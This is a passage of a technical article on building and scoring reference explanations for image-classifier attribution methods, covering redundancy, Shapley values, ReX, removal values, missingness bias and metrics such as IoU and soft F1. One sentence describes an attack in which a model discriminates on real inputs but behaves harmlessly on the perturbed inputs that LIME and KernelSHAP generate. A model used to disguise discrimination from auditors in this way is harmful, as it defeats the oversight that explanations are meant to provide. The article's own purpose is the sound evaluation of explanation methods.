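| Fall in output when one square is removed | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Sufficient explanations (rest masked) | {A}, {B} | {A, B} | Empty set |
| Explanations over all four images | {A}, {B} | {A, B} | {A, B} |
| Necessary explanations | {A, B} | {A}, {B} | {A}, {B} |
| Complete explanations | {A, B} | {A, B} | None |
| Shapley values of A and B | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | 0, 0 |

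Every entry is correct, but the rows measure different things. The second row shows what would happen if A disappeared, and the third shows how little of the image would have been enough. The Shapley values divide the output fairly between the squares, but they can't distinguish "A or B" from "A and B", although removing A changes the output only under "A and B". Any other method whose values must sum to the change from the blank image, and which treats interchangeable squares alike, also has to give each square ½ under both rules. Under "exactly one", the Shapley values are zero although removing either square changes the output.

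The reference explanation therefore depends on which of these questions it is meant to answer, and the maker of the reference has to specify this even after writing the classifier by hand.

### Redundancy in trained networks

"A or B" is a case of redundancy, in which more than one part of the image would be enough for the same output. Redundancy is common in trained networks. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) divides each photograph into 49 patches and searches for minimal combinations that keep most of the network's confidence in the class. A later account of this work, *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), reports that about 30% of 5,000 ImageNet photographs had more than one minimal combination that kept at least 90% of the original confidence. Two combinations counted as different if they shared at most one patch.

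Finding more than one explanation for a classification can reveal mistakes. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and Kroening, 2023) describes a photograph of a tennis player that ResNet50 classified as "tennis racket". Two small sets of pixels that included part of the racket were each enough to produce this classification, with a confidence of about 0.23. Part of the player's shorts was also enough, with a confidence of 0.25. A tool that returned only one explanation could have shown the racket and missed the shorts.

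ReX, the tool that Chockler, Kelly and colleagues present in their 2026 paper, searches for sufficient explanations without access to the network's internals. It works as follows:

1. Divide the image at random into four rectangles, mask every combination of them and record which masked images keep the class.
2. Divide the rectangles that matter into four again and repeat, until they contain fewer than 10 pixels or all four matter equally.
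3. Repeat the whole process from different starting divisions, 20 by default, and average the results into a ranking of pixels.
4. Starting from a fully masked image, reveal pixels in the order of the ranking until the original class returns.

The revealed pixels are sufficient, but they may not be a minimal set. Checking exactly whether a set is a minimal sufficient explanation is co-NP-complete and intractable in general, so ReX approximates.

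The ranking uses a quantity called responsibility. The paper defines a pixel's sufficient responsibility as 1 divided by the size of the smallest sufficient explanation that contains it. If each square counts as one unit, both squares get 1 under "A or B" and ½ under "A and B". The paper's procedure seems instead to base responsibility on how many other regions have to be masked before a given region becomes decisive, which gives both squares ½ under "A or B" and 1 under "A and B". Anyone using responsibility as a reference explanation would need to choose between the two versions.

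On ImageNet photographs with ResNet50, ReX needed 3.3% of the image on average to recover the class. When the researchers applied the same final step to the rankings of other methods, Grad-CAM needed 4.9%, LIME 6.5% and integrated gradients 41%. This is good evidence that ReX finds smaller sufficient sets, which it is designed to do, but weaker evidence that the other maps are wrong. Under "A or B", a map of the correct Shapley values would rank the pixels of both squares equally, so the final step might reveal much of both squares before it completed either.

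### What a reference can do about redundancy

One option is to accept any minimal sufficient set as correct. Under "A or B", an explanation could then mark either A alone or B alone. This does not penalize tools designed to return a single answer, but it needs an extra rule for maps that mark both squares, since {A, B} is not a minimal sufficient set even though both squares are relevant. It would also give a full score to a tool that never finds the tennis player's shorts.

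Another option is to require all the minimal sets. The maker of a handwritten rule can list them from the rule, but the list can be very long. If a classifier requires at least 10 of 20 squares and all 20 are present, there are 184,756 minimal sufficient sets. Nobody has such a list for a trained network. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) collects as many sets per image as a heuristic search can find, so it may miss some. It is more practical to require the union of the sets, which under "A or B" is {A, B}. This tests whether a method finds everything relevant, but not whether it shows that one square would have been enough.

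The remaining option is to leave redundant images out. If only A is present under "A or B", all the definitions in the table agree: {A} is the only sufficient, necessary and complete explanation, removing A lowers the output by 1, and the Shapley values are 1 for A and 0 for B. Such images make a good first test because a method's failure on them can't be attributed to a different choice of definition. The drawback is that success on them is only weak evidence of success on images with redundancy, which make up nearly a third of ImageNet photographs by the 49-patch criterion.

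### What attribution numbers cannot tell

The two squares show that attributions can be identical even when behaviour differs. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a much more general result about methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its values sum to the difference between the output for the image and the average output for the baseline. (This sense of "complete" is unrelated to the complete explanations above.) It is linear if, whenever the output is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the value it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

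A single pixel is enough to illustrate the idea behind the proof. Suppose its brightness is 0.5, the baseline is black (0), and three classifiers all output 0 for black and 0.5 for the actual brightness. At 0.5, the first classifier's output is rising with brightness, the second's is falling after an earlier peak, and the third's has levelled off. A complete method has to give the pixel a value of 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 in all three cases, so the value doesn't show whether making the pixel brighter would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged.

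The theorem requires that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood of interest. It also requires a class of models flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the current value with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere, which neural networks of reasonable size are. Under these conditions, for any behaviour near the current value and any attribution, the class contains a model that has both. Now suppose someone uses only the attributions to decide between two hypotheses about the model's behaviour near that value. Let the specificity be the worst-case probability of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and the sensitivity the worst-case probability of rejecting it when the second is true. Then

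specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin achieves a sum of exactly 1, so nobody can guarantee to do better than guessing.

The theorem is a worst-case result. It shows that the class contains misleading models, but not that any particular trained network is one of them, and training might tend to avoid them. It also doesn't apply to all methods or all questions. Most attribution methods give the right answer for linear models, and the gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes. Running the model on many altered inputs also works. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, for 10 pixels and a model whose output changes no faster than its input, about 20,000 runs would detect a 1% change in output from a 5% change in input more than 90% of the time, without false alarms.

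To see whether the problem arises in practice, they trained ten networks on each of three collections of small images: handwritten digits, clothing, and the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10. They took 20 test images from each collection and sampled 10 pixels at a time. They varied each pixel's brightness by up to 10% of its range and measured whether raising it increased the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. SHAP and integrated gradients predicted both little better than chance. So did the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, to which the theorem does not apply. This suggests that the task itself is part of the difficulty, since one pixel usually has little influence on an image classifier. The experiment is a poor guide to how well the methods identify whole objects or regions.

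The theorem does not cover the two squares, which can only be present or absent. If the classifier used just one square, a complete and linear method would give exactly the effect of removing it. The difficulty with two squares comes from their interaction.

### Tests with AND and OR

Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) tested such interactions directly in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*. They built 21 datasets from logical rules, using short sequences of numbers instead of images. Some rules used only one type of gate (AND, OR or "exactly one") and others mixed the types, mostly with two or three inputs per gate. Every sequence also contained inputs that the rule ignored. They generated every possible combination of inputs, so they could derive both the minimal sets of inputs that determine the answer and the full set of relevant ones. For example, all inputs are needed to determine that an AND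 gate outputs "true", but a single false input is enough to determine that it outputs "false", while an OR gate outputs "true" if any input is true and "false" only if all are false.

They trained small convolutional networks and transformers in 336 experiments and applied 14 attribution methods, some of which work with only one kind of network. About three quarters of the networks reached 100% accuracy, and the main results use only those. Two error rates compare the scores of relevant inputs with that of the highest-scoring irrelevant input. The first is the share of sequences in which a method gave an input from a minimal set a lower score than that irrelevant input. The second is the share of all relevant inputs that scored lower than it. The table shows averages over the two classes.

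| Method | Sequences with a needed input below the yardstick | Relevant inputs below the yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 26% | 22% |
| DeepLIFT | 32% | 26% |
| KernelSHAP | 45% | 36% |
| Grad-CAM | 46% | 39% |
| SHAP-IQ, a version of SHAP that also scores interactions | 52% | 35% |
| LRP for transformers, one of several variants | 53% | 44% |

No method was reliable for any type of rule, and all had difficulty with "exactly one". Many made more errors when a gate needed all its inputs than when one was enough, while Grad-CAM tended to make fewer. An average score can therefore hide which kind of rule a method gets wrong.

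The researchers favoured the methods by choosing, for each one, the treatment of negative scores that gave the fewest errors. But the test is strict, because a single irrelevant input with a high score is enough to produce an error. Perfect accuracy shows that the network's class follows the rule, but Schwenke and Atzmueller acknowledge that its numerical score may still shift slightly when an irrelevant input changes. Methods that explain this score may then be right to give that input some credit, though that hardly justifies ranking it above an input that decides the class.

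Schwenke and Atzmueller expect most image classes to resemble a mixture of AND and OR, since an object combines parts that can each look different or appear in different places. They expect "exactly one" to be rare, because a dog in a picture does not rule out a cat. This is plausible, but they did not test it on images.

### Are pixels causally independent?

All the definitions for images above treat pixels as causally independent, so that changing one leaves the others as they were. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues argue that the relations between pixels in a photograph are correlational, not causal. A cat's ear usually appears near an eye because both belong to the cat, but covering the ear in the picture does not change the pixels that show the eye, and the classifier receives only the pixels.

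The reply is convincing if the question is what the classifier's output depends on, because the classifier's inputs are numbers that anyone can change independently of one another. The reply doesn't settle what would have happened if the scene in front of the camera had been different. Changing an object in the scene is different from editing its pixels in the image file, just as turning up a lamp is different from editing the file to make it brighter.

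Suppose tile A lies on tile B on a table and hides it. The picture shows only A, and the rule is "A or B". Painting over A in the picture with the background changes the output to 0, so {A} is necessary. Taking A off the table instead reveals B, and the output stays at 1. This has the same structure as the Suzy and Billy example, with B as the backup. Placing A on the table is not a cause under the but-for test, because the output would have been 1 without it. It is still a cause under Halpern's definition, which allows us to hold fixed the fact that B was hidden.

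Chockler and Halpern construct a similar case with two linked pixels, where switching the first on forces the second off. They note that existing tools ignore such links, and they leave the problem to future research. Solving it for a photograph would require a model of the scene in addition to the classifier. The makers of computer-generated images have such a model, so FunnyBirds can remove a wing and show what was behind it.

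## What must be fixed before there is one right answer

What appears behind a removed wing is a choice, and the maker of a reference has to make several such choices. Each can change the correct answer, even if the classifier's rule fits on one line. The maker must specify:

- the function, meaning the classifier's output for every image in the test, including altered ones;
- the units that receive importance, such as pixels, patches or parts of an object;
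- the removal value;
- the output to explain, which can be the class, a logit, a probability or a contrast between two classes;
- the causal question, such as whether the units are sufficient or necessary for the output;
- the form of the answer, which can be a mask, a ranking, signs or numbers.

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attribution methods, and its first items cover much the same information about the method. If the reference and the method differ on any of these points, the method's map can differ from the reference without being wrong.

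### A classifier that counts colours

Suppose a picture of 4 by 4 pixels has 5 red pixels, 3 blue ones and 8 grey ones. The classifier counts the red and the blue pixels, uses the two counts as logits and applies softmax. With r red and b blue pixels, the probability of red is

p(red) = exp(r) / (exp(r) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − r))

The class is "red" only if red pixels outnumber blue ones. Grey pixels add to neither count, so turning a pixel grey is a natural way to remove it. The table shows the effect of doing this to one pixel.

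| Output explained | Original value | One red pixel turned grey | One blue pixel turned grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class | Red | No change | No change |
| Red logit | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Red logit minus blue logit | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Probability of red | 0.881 | 0.731 | 0.953 |

Blue pixels don't affect the red logit, but they lower the probability of red, so a map that leaves them blank is correct for the logit and wrong for the probability.

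With only two colours, the probability of red always rises and falls with the contrast between the red and blue logits. This is no longer true if the picture also has two green pixels, counted separately. Turning one of them grey raises the probability of red from 0.844 to 0.867 but does not change the contrast between red and blue.

Conversely, an input can affect a logit without affecting the probability. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built small models with known mechanisms. In one of them, some inputs add the same amount to every logit, and softmax cancels these additions. If a purple pixel added 1 to both the red and the blue count, it would matter as much as a red pixel for the red logit but not at all for the probability.

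A mismatch of this kind affects one comparison in AttributionLab. In the main test, Zhang and colleagues used a network that counts pixels of several colours. Their reference gives +1 to pixels of the most common colour, −1 to those of other colours and 0 to the background. These signs are right for the winning colour's probability. But for Occlusion they measured the change in the winning colour's logit (its output before softmax), which pixels of other colours do not affect. A correct Occlusion map of that logit leaves those pixels blank, but comparing it with the reference counts them as missed.

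### The function on altered images

Two programs can agree on every original picture and still need different reference explanations. Suppose one program counts a pixel as red only if it is one exact shade, while another counts every pixel as red unless it is blue or grey. They give identical outputs for all pictures made only of that red, blue and grey. But if a tester replaces a red pixel with black, the first program's probability of red falls to 0.731, while the second's stays at 0.881 because it still counts the pixel as red.

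The dataset's labels cannot show which program a network resembles, because the dataset contains no black pixels. We can find out by running the network on the altered picture, but its response may be erratic. Zhang and colleagues imitated this with a version of their colour counter that gives unpredictable outputs when a picture contains any colour it wasn't designed to handle.

An attacker can also exploit the gap. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack by Slack and colleagues, who trained a model that discriminated on real data but not on the artificial inputs that LIME and KernelSHAP generate. The explanations looked harmless because they described the model's behaviour on inputs that would never occur in use.

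### The units

Suppose a patch of 2 by 2 pixels contains two red and two blue pixels. If the whole patch turns grey, three red pixels and one blue pixel remain, and the probability of red is still 0.881. The patch as a whole therefore has no importance for the probability, although each of its four pixels has some.

The importance of a group of pixels isn't the sum of the importance of its single pixels either. Turning one of the five red pixels grey lowers the probability by 0.150, and five times that is 0.749. Turning all five grey lowers it by 0.833, from 0.881 to 0.047.

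Units can also be smaller than a pixel. If the program requires a pixel's red, green and blue values all to match a target shade, changing any one of them removes the pixel from the count. Each value then has the same effect as the whole pixel, and the three separate effects add up to three times that amount. Dividing a reference for pixels by three therefore doesn't give a reference for colour values.

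### The causal question and the form of the answer

As with the two squares, which pixels caused the class "red" depends on the definition of cause. If everything else turns grey, a single red pixel is enough to keep the class. Chockler and Halpern note that existing tools produce explanations relative to the original image and all its partial coverings. A set of pixels that guarantees the class in all of those images needs four red pixels, because all three blue ones may be visible. Turning two red pixels grey is enough to change the class.

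The numbers also depend on the measure used. For the probability of red, with grey as the removal value, the Shapley values are 0.173 for each red pixel and −0.161 for each blue one. Removing one pixel from the complete picture has an effect of 0.150 for a red pixel and −0.072 for a blue one. A blue pixel therefore matters almost as much as a red one by Shapley value, but about half as much by single-pixel removal.

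A less detailed answer avoids some of these differences but needs rules of its own. A mask of all the red and blue pixels correctly shows what the probability depends on, but not that the two colours have opposite effects. A ranking by signed value puts red first, grey second and blue last, whereas a ranking by magnitude puts blue ahead of grey. Signs can also be ambiguous. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) proposes that the sign should show whether increasing a feature moves the input towards the target class. A patient with Alzheimer's disease may have an unusually small hippocampus, which is evidence for the disease. A method that reports contributions to the disease score gives this feature a positive value, but the proposal would make it negative, because a larger hippocampus would lower the score.

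### Removal values

If the removal value is blue instead of grey, removing a red pixel leaves 4 red and 4 blue pixels, and the probability of red falls to 0.5. Removing a blue pixel now changes nothing. Removing a grey pixel adds a blue one and lowers the probability to 0.731, so the empty background now matters. These numbers are all correct, but they measure the effect of turning a pixel blue.

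Grey is a good removal value for the counting classifier because the rule ignores it, but photographs have no colour that every network ignores. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out 16-by-16-pixel patches of ImageNet photographs. As more patches disappeared, ResNet-50's predictions drifted towards a few unrelated classes, including "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". With a quarter of the image black, its predictions were largely unrelated to what was still visible. Jain and colleagues call this distortion missingness bias, after "missingness", the usual term for the absence of a feature from an input.

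The same bias affected explanations. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight removal colours. The regions it ranked highest matched across colours hardly more than randomly chosen regions would. This is strong evidence that a LIME map of such a network reflects the removal colour as well as the photograph.

Vision transformers let a tester avoid replacement colours. These networks divide the image into patches and process them as a set, so some can be left out. When Jain and colleagues did this, the networks' predictions mostly stayed the same or changed to related classes. Absence is therefore well defined for whole patches in a vision transformer, but not for single pixels or for convolutional networks, which need a complete grid. Retraining ResNet-50 on photographs with half the patches blacked out also reduced the bias. However, reference explanations for the retrained network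 may not apply to the original, which may depend on different features.

*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) calibrates models for inputs with missing parts and reports more accurate importance scores from LIME and SHAP. The image experiments removed parts by turning them black, but some of the brain scans already had black patches, which this kind of removal leaves unchanged.

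Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, require a removal value to remove information without pushing the image far off-distribution. They compared several common values, including black, noise and local averages, and none met both requirements. The values that removed more information also pushed the image further off-distribution. Even when an image contained only the removal value, the networks confidently assigned it a class in most cases.

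Picard and colleagues therefore generate a separate picture for each network, optimised to bring the input to the network's last layer as close to zero as possible. These pictures came closer to meeting both requirements. They differed greatly between networks, which suggests that a blank image for one network is not blank for another. Researchers comparing two networks would then have to either use a different removal value for each or use one that suits neither.

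### Whether absence is well defined in photographs

There are several ways to define a neutral image, and they can give different answers. The 2025 baseline guidelines describe a neutral input as one on the decision boundary, where the classifier favours neither class. For the counting classifier, a completely grey picture meets this condition, and so does the original picture with one red pixel turned blue, since it has 4 pixels of each colour. All eight coloured pixels contribute to the rise in probability from 0.5 to 0.881 if the grey picture is the baseline, but the one changed pixel accounts for the entire rise if the recoloured picture is. Any of the five red pixels could be the one changed, so the condition alone does not determine which pixels get credit.

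In medicine, the absence of a signal can indicate disease. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of pressure recordings from the oesophagus, where low values can mean that the normal muscle contractions are missing. A black baseline then hides those areas from integrated gradients, as it does any black pixel. Lee and colleagues test a similar case, motivated by a heart rate of zero, which is highly informative but may be given no importance by a method that treats zero as "absent".

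Geiger and colleagues propose a stricter standard, semantic missingness, which requires the baseline to provide almost no evidence for the disease, be medically plausible and stay close to the patient's own image. They use a generative model to produce a healthy version of the scan. If this version differs from the original only in the diseased area, integrated gradients assigns zero to every pixel outside that area.

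That guarantee is a limited test of faithfulness, because any pixel that matches the baseline gets zero credit, whether or not it is relevant. Suppose a network reports pneumonia only if it detects both diseased lung tissue and a particular hospital's metal token. The healthy version of the X-ray would keep the token, so the token would get no credit although the output depends on it. The map would correctly show why this image scores higher than its healthy version, but not everything the output depends on. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) also uses this kind of contrast, for tissue slides, with patches from slides without tumours as the baseline for slides with them.

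Another approach is to remove an object and let a generative model fill the gap with plausible content. *Don't Just Look, Intervene* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about pictures, prefers this to blurring, which can leave the meaning of a region intact, and to flat colours, which can add a new meaning. But in its procedure, a second model lists items that should or should not appear in the picture to make the correct answer false, and the generative model is given that list. The result therefore shows whether different content in the region could change the answer, not whether the existing content supports it. For example, adding a second cup to an empty patch of table may change the answer to a question about how many cups there are.

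Filling the gap from its surroundings has a different problem. Picard and colleagues consider a network that recognises huskies by the snow in the background. If a tester removes the snow, the generative model will probably replace it with more snow, so the output hardly changes and the snow seems unimportant. If the tester removes the dog, the model also fills that gap with snow, which adds evidence for "husky".

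*Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) notes that a generative model may also alter parts of the picture outside the gap. The researchers repeated their experiment with a very different generative model and still found the main difference between how people and models describe scenes. This is good evidence that the finding doesn't come from the quirks of one generative model, but both generative models could still tend to replace snow with snow.

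An object's absence from a photograph is therefore well defined only once someone has said what would be there instead. "The dog is absent" could mean that its pixels are unavailable, that the camera photographed the same garden without it, or that another animal stood in its place. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues prefer synthetic images because the people who make them can remove a part without leaving artefacts. They still have to choose what the image shows once the part is gone, but they can produce exactly that image.

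### Stipulating the choices

A reference could stipulate these choices, provided that it states them. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues do this by basing their definition of importance on a predefined rule for altering the image. This is reasonable because a question about dependence has no answer until someone specifies the change. Sarpong and Commey likewise advise researchers to check, before concluding that two methods disagree, that both explain the same output, use the same units and treat absence the same way.

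The objection is that a stipulated reference favours methods that make the same choices. Suppose the reference for the counting classifier is the change in the probability of red when a single pixel turns grey. Occluding one pixel at a time with grey performs exactly this calculation, so it gets a perfect score. The Shapley values of 0.173 and −0.161 are also correct, but they score lower because they overstate the blue pixels relative to this reference.

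The choice of removal value alone can determine which explanation method scores best. For example, a linear model might compute f = 3x₁ + x₂ for two pixels with brightness 0.2 and 0.9. Setting the first pixel to zero lowers the output by 0.6 and setting the second to zero lowers it by 0.9, so the second seems more important. Darkening each pixel by 0.1 instead lowers the output by 0.3 and 0.1, so the first seems more important. The gradient ranks the pixels by their weights, 3 and 1, which agrees with the darkening test. Integrated gradients from a black baseline ranks them by weight times brightness, 0.6 and 0.9, which agrees with the test that sets pixels to zero.

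Picard and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear models and the deletion score. When the removal value is zero, integrated gradients, Occlusion, RISE and the gradient multiplied by the input get the best possible score. When it is random noise, they say, the gradient and SmoothGrad are best. The second result needs a correction because the noise they define is never negative. Adding it raises the output wherever the weight is positive, so starting with the highest weights gives the worst score. The result holds if the noise is subtracted. Either way, the effect depends on the weights and not on the original brightness, which is enough to support their main point. They also tested more than 15 methods on a ResNet50 with over 2,000 photographs and found that the methods' ranking changed considerably with the removal value.

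Giving every method the reference's output, units and removal value would make the comparison fairer, but methods that measure the same causal effect as the reference, such as Occlusion in the example above, would still have an advantage. A more conservative reference would include only what the competing definitions have in common. For the probability of red, removal effects and Shapley values have the same signs, positive for red pixels, negative for blue and zero for grey. A test of signs is therefore fair to both, though it can't detect errors in size.

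### Sensitivity and symmetry

The maker can also design the classifier so that different definitions agree. Zhang and colleagues require theirs to have two properties, sensitivity and symmetry. Sensitivity means that adding any relevant pixel to the background, or removing one from it, changes the output. Symmetry means that every relevant pixel changes the output equally. Together, these properties justify a reference that marks all the relevant pixels with the same value.

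The red logit has both properties. Each red pixel adds 1, regardless of which others are present, so its removal effect and its Shapley value are both 1. For the probability of red, the two measures differ, but each measure still gives all five red pixels the same value.

Without sensitivity, it may be unclear which pixels belong in the mask. If a classifier outputs "red" for any picture with at least three red pixels, and a picture has five, removing any one of them does not change the output. Because of this redundancy, a map that marks only three could be right or wrong depending on the definition of cause. Trained networks have a related problem. Zhang and colleagues point out that a network may recognise a square by its corners alone. A reference that marked the whole square would then penalise a faithful map for leaving out the middle.

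Without symmetry, the reference mask may mark the right pixels but give them the wrong values. If red pixels in the left half of the picture counted double, a faithful map would be brighter on the left, and scoring it against a uniform reference would register this as an error.

Whether a classifier has these properties depends on the other choices. If the output is the class, the counting classifier lacks sensitivity, because turning one red pixel grey leaves the class as "red". Even if the output is the probability, the classifier can lack sensitivity in practice. With 50 red pixels and 3 blue ones, the probability of red is so close to 1 that a computer using standard double precision stores it as exactly 1, both before and after a pixel is turned grey.

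After softmax, symmetry does not hold between pixels of different colours, because a red pixel changes the probability by 0.150 and a blue one by 0.072. When there are several losing colours, their effects also differ from one another. In the picture with two green pixels, turning a blue pixel grey raises the probability of red by 0.066, while turning a green one grey raises it by 0.023. Zhang and colleagues give every losing colour a value of −1, which has the correct sign but does not reflect these differences in size.

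Both properties also concern one pixel at a time. Another of Zhang and colleagues' networks counts the white pixels in a black-and-white picture and outputs the remainder after division by 30. With 100 white pixels the output is 10, and removing one pixel changes it to 9, but removing 30 leaves it at 10. In an ordinary deletion test, those 30 pixels would appear irrelevant, so Zhang and colleagues changed the test to remove one pixel at a time and compare each output with the one before. Removing a pixel can also raise the output, as it does with 90 white pixels, when the output goes from 0 to 29. The white pixels are still interchangeable, so a uniform mask correctly shows which pixels matter, but the test can't show whether a method would correctly rank pixels of unequal importance.

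## Scoring an explanation against the reference

An attribution map rarely matches its reference exactly, so a benchmark needs a score for how close the map is. Researchers use several scores, and the same map can do well on one and badly on another. For example, suppose an image has four pixels and only the first two are relevant, so the reference mask is (1, 1, 0, 0), and a method returns the map (1.0, 0.2, 0.6, 0.2).

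### Comparing a map with a mask

Most references are masks. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues found explicit or implicit masks in twelve of the sixteen image benchmarks they reviewed. A common score for a mask is the share of all attribution that falls inside it:

share inside = Σ |aᵢ| over the relevant pixels / Σ |aᵢ| over all pixels

In the example, this is 1.2 / 2.0 = 0.6. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) call this score relevance mass accuracy in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, a benchmark in which a network answers questions about computer-generated pictures of coloured objects. Zhou and colleagues call it Attr%. Arias-Duart, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues (2021), in *Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases*, call their version, for mosaics of photographs, Focus. The versions treat negative numbers differently. Attr% uses magnitudes, Focus counts only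 positive values, and relevance mass accuracy requires a map that already consists of positive numbers.

How the values are made positive affects the score. A colour image has three values per pixel, and Arras and colleagues tried ten ways of combining them, then reported the highest-scoring one for each method. For mass accuracy, the best combinations squared the values. Squaring the example map gives (1.00, 0.04, 0.36, 0.04), which raises the share inside from 0.60 to 0.72 without changing how the pixels rank.

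Top-k accuracy, which Arras and colleagues call relevance rank accuracy, uses only the order of the map's pixel values. If the mask contains k pixels, the score is the fraction of the map's k highest pixels that lie in the mask. The two highest pixels in the example are the first, which is in the mask, and the third, which is not, so the score is 0.5. Extreme values affect this score less than they affect the share inside the mask. If the third pixel had a value of 6.0, the share inside would fall to 0.16, but top-2 accuracy would still be 0.5.

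Intersection over union (IoU) turns the map into a mask by keeping every pixel above a threshold, then divides the number of pixels in both this mask and the reference mask by the number in either. Suppose the reference mask contains the first two pixels. If a threshold of 0.5 keeps the first and third pixels of the map, the IoU is 1/3. If a threshold of 0.7 keeps only the first, it is 1/2. *Quantifying Explainability of Saliency Methods in Deep Neural Networks with a Synthetic Dataset* (2020) describes an earlier benchmark of artificial flowers that used IoU, but uses precision, recall and related measures instead. It also labels the object's location separately from the features that distinguish its class, because the two may differ.

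Precision is the fraction of marked pixels that are relevant, and recall is the fraction of relevant pixels that are marked. Zhang and colleagues use "soft" versions that need no threshold. With gᵢ for the reference and the map scaled so that its values lie between −1 and 1, they are

precision = Σ |aᵢgᵢ| / Σ |aᵢ|,  recall = Σ |aᵢgᵢ| / Σ |gᵢ|,  F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For a mask, soft precision equals the share inside. In the example, precision, recall and F1 are all 0.6. Zhang and colleagues pass a method if its F1 is at least 0.5, so this map would pass, but it would fail a test that required an IoU of at least 0.5.

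Soft recall also has a weakness, because it penalises a map for giving relevant pixels unequal values. Suppose a map marks all 100 relevant pixels and nothing else, but gives one of them a value of 1 and the others 0.1. Its precision is perfect, but its recall is 0.11 and its F1 is 0.20, so it fails. This penalty is fair only if the pixels are equally important, which is why the symmetry of the colour-counting network matters.

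### Comparing two sets of numbers

A mask can't express that one pixel matters twice as much as another. For references that give a number for each pixel, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2023), in *Assessing Fidelity in XAI post-hoc techniques*, treat the map and the reference as probability distributions, each with a total of 1. The example map becomes (0.5, 0.1, 0.3, 0.1) and its mask becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0). Three scores compare such distributions:

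- **Similarity** adds up the smaller of the two values at each pixel, here 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. A perfect map scores 1.
- **Earth mover's distance** is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount moved times the distance. If the four pixels form a row, 0.3 has to move one pixel and 0.1 has to move two, which gives 0.5. A perfect map scores 0.
- **Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence** is Σ gᵢ log(gᵢ / eᵢ), where e is the map. Here it is 0.5 log(0.5 / 0.5) + 0.5 log(0.5 / 0.1) = 0.80. A perfect map scores 0, and as *A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth* (2023) points out, there is no upper limit.

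Only the earth mover's distance depends on where the pixels are. Swapping the third and fourth values of the map raises it from 0.5 to 0.7 and leaves the other two scores unchanged. Shuffling the pixels of the map and the reference in the same way does not change the similarity score, although Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti describe it as preserving spatial structure.

KL divergence is infinite if the map gives exactly zero to any relevant pixel. To avoid this, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues add a small constant to the formula, but then the score can depend mostly on the constant. A map that puts all its importance on the first pixel scores 2.8 if the constant is 0.001 and 10.8 if it is 10⁻¹⁰. This makes KL divergence a poor choice for methods that mark few pixels.

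They also use AUC-Borji, a score from research on where people look in pictures. It needs only a mask of the relevant pixels, and measures how often a relevant pixel has a higher value in the explanation map than a pixel drawn at random, with ties counting half. If the random pixels can come from anywhere in the image, some of them will be relevant too, so a perfect map doesn't reach 1.

### What a useless map would score

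A uniform map, which gives every pixel the same value, contains no information about the classifier. The table compares the uniform map's scores with those of the example map. The top-2 accuracy is for a tester who breaks ties at random.

| Score | Reference needed | Example map | Uniform map | Perfect map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share inside | Mask | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Top-2 accuracy | Mask | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
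| IoU at threshold 0.5 | Mask | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Soft F1 | Mask, or signs | 0.60 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Similarity | Non-negative numbers | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Earth mover's distance | Non-negative numbers and positions | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 |
| KL divergence | Non-negative numbers | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0 |
| AUC-Borji | Mask | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The example map is better than the uniform one on four scores, equal on one and worse on three, so whether it is better than no explanation depends on the score.

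The share of a uniform map's attribution that falls inside the relevant region equals the region's share of the image. Zhou and colleagues therefore plot this share, Attr%, against the size of the region, with chance as the diagonal. A share of 0.6 is weak evidence for a method if the region fills half the image and strong evidence if it fills 1%. The chance level is higher for soft F1. If the region fills a fraction p of the image, a uniform map has a precision of p and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 2p / (1 + p). A uniform map therefore passes a threshold of 0.5 whenever the region fills at least a third of the image.

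Besides a uniform map, another useless map worth comparing is one that always points to the centre of the image. Arras and colleagues note that this does well on ordinary photographs when the test is whether a map's highest point falls on the object, because the object is often in the middle. Their pictures have objects in random places, which removes this advantage.

### Coarse maps and partial answers

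Some methods can't get a high score even when they find the right place. For example, a Grad-CAM map with 49 cells, each covering 32 by 32 pixels, can't single out a mark of 16 by 16 pixels inside one cell. The best possible map puts all its attribution on that cell, so only a quarter of it falls on the mark. This is 49 times the chance level, but well below the best possible score for a method that can mark single pixels. In practice, software also blurs the map when enlarging it, which spreads the attribution further. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues blame this enlargement for the poor results of Grad-CAM and related methods in their 2023 comparison.

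Zhang and colleagues compare Grad-CAM and two other coarse methods with a smoothed reference to compensate for their low resolution. This fairly tests whether a method works as well as its resolution allows, but the results are not comparable with scores against a sharp mask. For someone trying to find a small timestamp in an X-ray, the coarseness is a defect, so the lower score against the sharp mask is the relevant one.

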